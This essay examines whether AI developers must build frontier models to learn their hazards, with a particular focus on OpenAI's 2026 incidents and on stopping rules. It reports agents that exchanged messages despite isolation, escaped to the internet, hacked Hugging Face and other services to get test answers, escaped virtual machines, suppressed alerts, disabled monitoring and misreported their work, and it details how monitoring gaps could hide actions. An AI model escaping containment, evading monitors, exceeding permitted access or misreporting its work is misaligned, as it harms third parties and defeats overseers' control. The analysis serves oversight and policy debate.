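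OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before they reached any customer, and cancelled it. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business.

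The tests worked, but the result casts some doubt on the premise that lessons from one model hold for the next. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and its successor had got worse at what OpenAI was trying to improve. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions on it. This repeats the loop in Bowman's plan and has the same weakness, since a model that fails a deception test and passes after retraining may have become either more honest or better at deceiving.

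### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face came out of research and testing, not a release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it never meant to publish. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, and that the leaders who dealt with the first security incident in July did not know how significant these signs were.

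On 4 July the agents' activity brought the shared service down. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline records the rebuild as complete.

In the tests, agents had to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, including on Hugging Face's servers. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but thought the grading program would also check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents declined to take part because they considered it unethical.

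IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests. They also obtained passwords and keys to Hugging Face's systems and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they broke into four other services. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) cites a lawsuit filed on 16 November by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

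Accounts differ on who told whom. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI dates its own alert to 19 July and says it made the connection the next day and notified Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Either way, Hugging Face went public about seven weeks after the first signs, before OpenAI had noticed that its agents were responsible. Infobae also reports an allegation that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that OpenAI took it for a normal part of testing.

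OpenAI investigated and found that its existing safeguards would have helped. It monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. In a separate experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT.

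The failure was visible in the agents' messages and reasoning, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI published its lessons from the long-running model on 20 July, the day it worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had learned to monitor whole sessions in one part of the company but left much more dangerous tests in another part without that protection.

### Failures that came out months later

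The Medicare case began in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but didn't tell the government until September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly, according to the Russian site The Geek. Infobae's summary of the California lawsuit mentions a foreign government's databases containing health information, which may be the same case. The delay was a failure to correct the mistake, because a victim has little reason to search its records until the company reports what its agents did.

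Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Some of the incidents dated back to April. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta has also reported that its models reached outside organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

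Government testers had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute began a routine evaluation on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another company's models. So the problem was not just one company's carelessness, and news of the Hugging Face attack had not prevented these later events.

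### Whether the fixes held

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the attack.

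OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect each token that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a substantial expense that a less careful competitor could avoid.

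A research model escaped again on 20 September. It was stuck on a search task and used a configuration error to consult a public chatbot. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early version of a Reuters report, dated the escape to 2 September. That appears to be a mistake, because ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement, which gives 20 September.

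The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's staff therefore took about five times as long to stop the run as the company's rule for the most serious alerts allows. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, judged the upgrades made after the July attack insufficient.

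They had helped, though. OpenAI noticed this escape within minutes, whereas in July it had taken weeks, and the agent only asked a chatbot a question instead of breaking into a company. OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. People disagree about how long it had paused, mainly because they start counting on different days. Infobae's October report counts eleven days from the escape, while the California lawsuit counts five from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September.

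The model that escaped in September had been working in an "offline world", a stored copy of the web that OpenAI had built to replace the live internet, so removing the live connection had not been enough. During the pause, OpenAI had its most capable hacking models try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every connection the company had kept after July for purposes such as record-keeping. They also escaped from virtual machines and found a way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

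OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this large-scale testing of containment, in which OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found. The company has since made such testing a condition of its safety cases for training. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, and new flaws became much rarer as the search went on, but OpenAI warned that more capable models might find others. The Straits Times reports that the testing also exposed a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, and that corrected versions have been released.

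On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, after each had sent one researcher to work inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

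These findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they do not show that the August upgrades failed. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a summary, from which the company could remove sensitive material.

According to Scripps News, OpenAI announced in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. No further escape from frontier training had become public by mid-November, but six weeks is a short time, because some earlier incidents took months to come to light.

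### Two readings of the same events

OpenAI wrote that its experience with its long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company has to use a model in a limited way, watch it closely and be able to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes two of its leaders, Altman and Pachocki, making a similar argument about society. They compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that California had singled out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

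Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that RL has to happen and tries to keep incidents down, when it should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but not if the possible damage had no limit.

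The critics are right that in July the repairs came after outsiders had suffered, and that the first repair did not last. OpenAI could have known without the attack on Hugging Face that it needed the precautions it added afterwards, such as isolating untrusted code, monitoring dangerous tests and being able to stop them. Bonta's word "foreseeable" fits the kind of failure better than its details, which were informative. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams taught them to seek each other out even when they were supposed to work alone. A developer probably could not have learned this without training such agents, but could have learned it in better isolation.

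OpenAI's reading is strongest for the long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company found the fault while it controlled the model and few people could be hurt. These cases show the value of studying a model before release, but not that early failures stay small when a company neglects to watch. The July attack remained small partly because the agents were trying to pass a test. Agents with the same access and more destructive aims could have done far more harm.

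### The failures missing from the record

Both sides argue from failures that somebody noticed, which are not a representative sample of all failures. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the higher figure is not a count of successful attacks. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

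The number of published incidents depends on how hard people look for them. OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity after July, so some of the increase comes from the search rather than from worse behaviour. A company that looked less would have fewer incidents to publish, so these counts are a poor way to compare companies.

Suppose a company has found 80 incidents. If its methods catch 90% of them, it has missed about 9. If they catch half, it has missed another 80. Nobody knows the true rate for OpenAI. The METR and Redwood estimate shows that its monitors could not have flagged every incident before the August upgrades, because they did not cover some of the traffic. The missed incidents may also be worse than the detected ones, since an agent that switches off its monitor is more likely to be doing something it should not. By contrast, the agents in July discussed their plans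 in writing that OpenAI could read afterwards.

The record also leaves out successes, because faults that engineers find and fix during training rarely make the news. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra probably did only because people were expecting a release. The published cases may therefore overstate the share of failures that reach outsiders, though they understate the total number of failures.

All of the recorded failures were recoverable. This is good evidence that today's models seldom cause unrecoverable ones, but it is weaker than it looks. If each of 80 incidents had an independent 1% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, there would still be a 45% chance that none did, and few people would accept a 1% risk of that kind even once. The real chance was probably far below 1% in most of these cases, because the agents were trying to get test answers and were not very good at hiding,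 but we can't infer that from the number of incidents. The record might also omit a permanent loss of control, because there might be nobody left to add it.

Outsiders with access to a company's systems could find some failures that the company misses because it searches poorly. They could also measure how much it misses by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors catch. In November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced a trial that will give Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage work or conceal what they do. But it may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, so Apollo could not estimate how many failures happened in the periods it does not see.

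## Whether the argument serves the developers who make it

The companies that know most about how their models fail also earn money by building them. Critics therefore suspect that "we cannot know until we train it" is a convenient thing for developers to say. They make four charges:

- Developers have a motive to say it, because they profit from building.
- They are confident about AI's benefits but claim not to know about its harms.
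- They treat good results and failures alike as support for building.
- They control the evidence, while other people bear much of the harm.

All of these charges are consistent with hazards being hard to predict in detail. They are about what developers do with that fact, and a developer could be guilty of one but not the others.

### The profit motive

Harlan Stewart of MIRI came close to questioning OpenAI's motives in his 2025 reply to the company. He argued that it often does things its earlier statements would call dangerous, so it needs to have changed its mind about something, which makes its explanations confusing. OpenAI had described AI progress as continuous and therefore easier to manage, but it also expected that within a few years AI would begin to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. Forecasters call progress continuous when new results fit the trend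 in past data. Stewart pointed out that being predictable doesn't make an upheaval safer. California's attorney general more bluntly blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth first.

Developers' motives don't make their argument false, and they matter only where outsiders can't check the claims. Outsiders can check some of the case for building the models, since researchers publish many of their experiments, but they have to take the company's word for other parts, such as the claim that a smaller model would not have revealed the same hazard.

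Suppose an outsider thinks it 60% likely that a company has to train a larger model to learn about some hazard. An expert with nothing to gain would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A company with a product to sell might say so 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim from the expert should raise the outsider's estimate to about 87%, but hearing it from the company should raise it only to about 61%. The company may well be right, but its claim is very weak evidence because it would probably say the same thing if it were wrong.

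People with no stake in an AI company also think that developers learn about hazards by building. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics, and Wildavsky defended trial and error in 1988, long before chatbots were commercial products. Gans reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. However, they support learning by modest steps, and none of them makes the case that would suit a company best, which is for training the most capable model as soon as possible. Wildavsky wanted many small trials, Gans's result covers only harms that people can recover from, and Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be legally liable for what their AI agents do.

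In 2023, Anthropic itself raised the possibility that it was biased. It noted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, and added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The remark was about its forecast of very rapid progress, not its case for studying frontier models, but that case depends on the forecast because there is less reason to hurry to the frontier if powerful AI is a long way off. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, though it does not by itself correct any bias.

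The pauses of 2026 are better evidence of sincerity, because they were expensive. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI later wrote that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". According to InfoCom, the company said it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. A company that cared only about sales would probably have found a way to resume sooner.

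Even so, carrying on would have been expensive too. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and more incidents would have brought more lawsuits. Altman said GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been good for users, so cancelling it was partly an ordinary business decision. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will give up some revenue when a model visibly misbehaves. They are weak evidence of what it would do with a model that passed its tests but might still be dangerous, the case that most worries advocates of precaution.

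Caution can also be profitable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* directs readers, under the heading "AI safety or market control?", to a story about accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress. Safety rules cost money, and a rich company can pay for monitoring that a small competitor could not afford. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, tried to meet this objection in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He proposed that mandatory national rules apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and said they should avoid "entrenching incumbents".

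Unlike an expensive safety requirement, a ceiling on capability would stop the leading company first and let the others catch up, so a leader that proposes one is giving something away. But a leader could gain from how a government writes the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the framework that OpenAI proposed to American policymakers. It finds that the company specified preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Everything else in the framework depends on those last three.

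Developers can have a financial motive for urging caution as well as for building. That motive is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't help determine which are true.

### Confidence about benefits and doubt about harms

Stewart's more specific complaint was that OpenAI applied its principle of "embracing uncertainty" unevenly. He thought the company passed over well-known arguments for how AI could go wrong while relying on unproven assumptions about how it could go right. He gave two examples from OpenAI's own record.

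One example concerns AI-written critiques, which OpenAI presented as a safety technique that keeps working as models improve. In research that OpenAI published in June 2022, such critiques had helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. A year later, OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques would "not scale to superintelligence", and Stewart objected that the 2025 post left this out. But the announcement concerned techniques that depend on people's ability to supervise AI, and critiques are an attempt to improve that ability. The example therefore shows at most that OpenAI was more hopeful in 2025 than in 2023.

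His other example has held up better. OpenAI's 2025 post recommended secure containment for powerful agents. In 2015 Altman had listed similar measures, including computers with no network connection, but wrote that he was not very optimistic that any of them would work "for anything except accidental errors". In 2026 OpenAI's own models found weaknesses in almost every part of its containment. In November OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on containment alone for highly capable models, which is close to Altman's earlier view.

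It is reasonable to be somewhat more confident about AI's benefits than about its dangers, because people can already see the benefits of present models but have never seen an AI catastrophe. In their November post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, point to faster scientific discovery, new businesses and better defence against cyberattacks, and they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Developers have less reason to apply this confidence to much more capable models, because if the hazards of present models are a poor guide to the next ones, so are the benefits. A developer who says that nobody can know what the next model will do has to be as unsure about its benefits as about its dangers.

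Pachocki has been more consistent. In an essay dated 22 November 2026, he predicted further "transformative capabilities" as models improved, and wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He took this as a reason for companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI is much franker about the dangers of its product than the tobacco and oil companies that Stewart compared it with, but the later history of those industries shows what to look for. The committee behind the 1954 tobacco advertisement promised to pay for research into smoking and health. The companies went on calling for more research for decades, even though some of their own scientists had long accepted the link with cancer, as documents from lawsuits showed. The clearest sign of bad faith was the difference between what the companies knew and what they told the public. The nearest parallel at OpenAI is California's allegation,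 not yet tested in court, that the company told investigators about many more incidents than it had published.

Mobil had expected better answers on global warming within a decade. That decade ended in 2007, when the United Nations' climate panel called warming unequivocal and said most of it was very likely the result of human activity. In the lines Stewart quotes from the advertisement, Mobil promised better decisions once the answers arrived but did not commit to any particular one. A developer that builds to find out can avoid this weakness by announcing beforehand how it will respond to each possible result.

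### Good and bad results that both support building

In 2025 OpenAI offered GPT-2, whose release did little visible harm, as an example of excessive caution. Brundage objected that, by this reasoning, people would need overwhelming evidence of danger before they could hold anything back. In July 2026 a long-running OpenAI model got out of its restricted environment, and OpenAI wrote that the experience had strengthened the case for iterative deployment (releasing models in steps). Brundage criticised only the use of GPT-2, but if a harmless release and a harmful failure both support iterative deployment, it seems no result could count against it.

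Under the rules of probability, nobody can reasonably expect to become more confident whatever happens. Suppose somebody is 70% sure that developers catch dangerous faults early, and thinks there is a 50% chance of an incident this year. If an incident would make this person 80% sure, a year without one must make them 60% sure, because the two outcomes are equally likely and the resulting figures must average to the present 70%.

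OpenAI can answer that it is defending two claims. The first is that tests designed in advance miss things that people discover only by using a model. The second is that people can make such discoveries without much harm. The failure of the long-running model supports the first claim because OpenAI's existing evaluations had not covered that behaviour, and the second because few people had access and OpenAI withdrew the model. The attack on Hugging Face also supports the first claim, but it is strong evidence against the second. So evidence can refute the argument, as long as its defenders keep the two claims separate and do not count every surprise as a success.

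Developers have also said, in general terms, what would change their minds. Anthropic planned in 2023 to raise the alarm if its safety techniques failed, but did not say how many failures it would take. OpenAI was vaguer, acknowledging in its 2025 post that evidence from more capable systems "could cause us to update our approach".

### Who holds the evidence

Stewart also objected to OpenAI's idea of what counts as evidence. He read the company as implying that only companies that keep building frontier models can learn anything meaningful about alignment. He added that these companies are gambling with humanity's survival without its knowledge or consent.

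Outsiders can also produce the evidence. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment used an ordinary commercial service, and others reproduced their result in openly published models. But outsiders depend on the developer for evidence about the newest models, how the company trained them and what went wrong inside the company. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

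Unlike a charge of greed, this objection would hold even if everyone at the company were honest. A sincere developer may still misjudge its own models, and nobody else can correct the error without seeing the data. The error can also harm people who have never used the model. Good intentions solve neither problem, so a developer has to answer the objection by changing how it works.

### What a sincere developer would do

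The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a way to judge such conduct in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of it to assess its benefits and risks. He treats introducing one as an experiment on society and applies the principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's choices and treat them fairly. From these he derives sixteen conditions that make such an experiment more acceptable.

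Several of them match what one would expect of a developer who really builds in order to learn.

| What the developer would do | Van de Poel's nearest conditions |
|---|---|
| Write down predictions before training | No direct counterpart, though he wants people to scale up deliberately so that they learn more and avoid large harms |
| Try cheaper sources of knowledge | People have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits |
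| Decide in advance what would make it stop | The people in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment |
| Give outsiders access to the evidence | They monitor the risks, and bodies with democratic legitimacy approve the experiment |
| Protect the people at risk and seek their consent | People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw; its risks are contained and fairly shared; someone reverses the harm or pays for it |

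Van de Poel wrote about introducing technologies into society, so his conditions fit the release of a model best. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a company can involve the public in its experiment before it releases anything.

A developer could do everything in the left-hand column and still be wrong to build, because the danger might be too great. The column shows only whether the developer acts as if it wants to find out.

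### Predictions and cheaper knowledge

OpenAI came close to predicting in advance when it forecast the misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, but it made those forecasts after training the model. Pachocki's November essay contains an earlier kind of prediction, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when that loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one half on average. He also expects that models will become harder to audit with current methods and will more often recognise when they are being tested.

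Researchers can check his predictions about auditing and test recognition when such models exist. The prediction about abilities can never be clearly proven wrong, because "transformative" is too vague. Still, developers forecast loss better than any other quantity, so a company could use a perplexity limit to decide whether a run was permissible before starting it. A limit on a particular ability, such as skill at hacking, would not work that early.

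Perplexity has drawbacks as a shared measure, however. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose that two equally good models read the same thousand words, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the words into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second company's model looks much better. The companies could correct for this by measuring loss per word or per character on an agreed text.

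Pachocki himself accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom. He also accepts that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This second problem is harder to correct, because a model could become more dangerous without any change in its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

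Both companies have sometimes tried cheaper ways to learn. While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Van de Poel's condition requires this, but OpenAI did it in response to an emergency. A developer that routinely built models in order to learn from them would say, before each large run, what it hoped to learn and why it could not learn that from a smaller model. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published on 28 September, concentrate on alignment, containment and monitoring. A company could meet the guidelines in all three areas without needing to learn anything from the run.

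### Rules for stopping

In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which promised to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if the company could meet safety standards, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that each set conditions for halting development when a company could not manage the risks well enough.

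In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, based on safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and on Risk Reports. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible, since a weak promise that a company will keep is worth more than a stronger one it would break under pressure. METR had also noted that developers might revise their policies as they came to understand the risks better. But this revision depended on where Anthropic's competitors stood, which doesn't affect how dangerous Anthropic's model is. A developer who builds in order to learn should stop on learning that the model is unsafe. If it continues because a competitor is close behind, it is building to compete rather than to learn, though that may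 be a respectable reason.

Anthropic has paused voluntarily since Transformer headlined its report on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and InfoCom reports that it made the decision independently of any security incident. The delay showed real restraint, but it is also consistent with the new policy's weaker promise, because Anthropic seems to have been ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged in September that it had a clear lead among the most capable models. The delay therefore does not show whether Anthropic would stop if it were behind.

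OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains a rule for stopping. If a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never intends to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, but top management can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision.

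In its stricter guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI called for safety documents, and ideally full safety cases, before any frontier RL run continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

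A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI wants to review training runs. The team that plans a run writes the safety case. A colleague from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If staff don't respond in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. If a new security flaw might invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. The leader in charge answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

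These are real stopping rules, fixed before anyone knows which run will break them. The automatic pause matters most because it does not depend on a manager who wants the run to continue. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in September and its shutdown equipment had worked, its research model would not have run for two and a half hours after the alarm.

The guidelines still have large gaps. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it has not promised to reach that standard by any date. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only RL, not a model's release or its use inside the company. By 18 November OpenAI was using safety cases, and it said in a post that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In the same post it wrote that its safety advisory group "may" review decisions about whether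 a model's protections are sufficient, so this review is optional.

Shared limits could solve the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge, because a company that stops does not fall behind if every developer has to stop at the same point. In his November essay, Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to cross a first limit, measured partly by perplexity, until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a replacement for the present method of monitoring. In that method, people or other models read a model's written reasoning.

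Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which companies could relax as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took control of the future away from people. They also justified the limits by arguing, according to InfoCom, that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand.

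This is very different from OpenAI's position in 2025, when it expected to learn how to align superintelligence by building steadily more capable systems. As a rule for stopping, though, it is unfinished, because no training run can break it until somebody chooses a number for the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

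### Access to the evidence

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and promised them employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

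The four organisations in OpenAI's November trial get some of the resources that the company's own researchers use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so the trial is a real test of OpenAI's beliefs about its models.

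OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, from Apollo's two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms would make it hard for OpenAI to conceal that it was withholding information, although readers might not learn what the information was.

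In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the trial and approves of the four organisations, but argues that the trial falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, and did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made earlier that month. He hopes the trial will lead to fuller access.

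### The people at risk

Developers have protected outsiders better since July, mainly by training models without a live internet connection. The September guidelines also ask companies to tell affected third parties about a serious incident as soon as possible and to publish what they learn. Lehane supports a law that would require prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems. Such a law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal before September.

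Consent is much harder to arrange. Van de Poel wants the people in an experiment to know about it, to have some influence over it and to be able to withdraw. In July, Hugging Face did not know it was in an experiment, so it could neither influence it nor withdraw. Nobody could ask permission from everyone an escaped agent might harm, so consent would have to rest mainly on his condition that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. Altman and Brockman agree that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they leave open how it would decide and what part governments would play.

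OpenAI has been cautious about giving governments a veto. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes the company's proposal for international standards on measuring capabilities, overseeing automated research and reporting incidents. OpenAI said these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a requirement for approval, so governments would know more about the models being built but could not necessarily block them.

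### Who writes the conditions and judges them

Most of these measures leave the developers in charge. OpenAI's managers review its safety cases and can overrule its advisory group. Outsiders study OpenAI's models on terms the company agreed to. The White House Accord relies on self-regulation, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, so they would have to meet the standards of a body they founded.

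The industries that developed safety cases divide the work differently. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and get it accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator. The operator writes the argument because it knows the platform best, but it cannot run the platform unless the regulator accepts the case. OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes are useful, but everyone involved in them works for the company that wants to train the model.

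Developers can fairly reply that nobody else is ready to judge. No government has long experience of assessing frontier models, and a regulator that relied on the developer for its facts might do no better than the developer's own safety staff. The companies have also asked for outside authority. Lehane called for Congress to pass mandatory national rules. Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, sets out five things that legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Republic World lists risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems among them. People who wanted only an excuse to build would be unlikely to ask for laws that could stop them, although they might ask for weak ones.

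The objection therefore shows that outsiders have to trust developers when trust is hardest, with an expensive run, a close competitor and incomplete evidence of danger. It does not show that developers are insincere. But as long as nobody outside the company can refuse permission, a developer that finds its own conditions too burdensome can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February.
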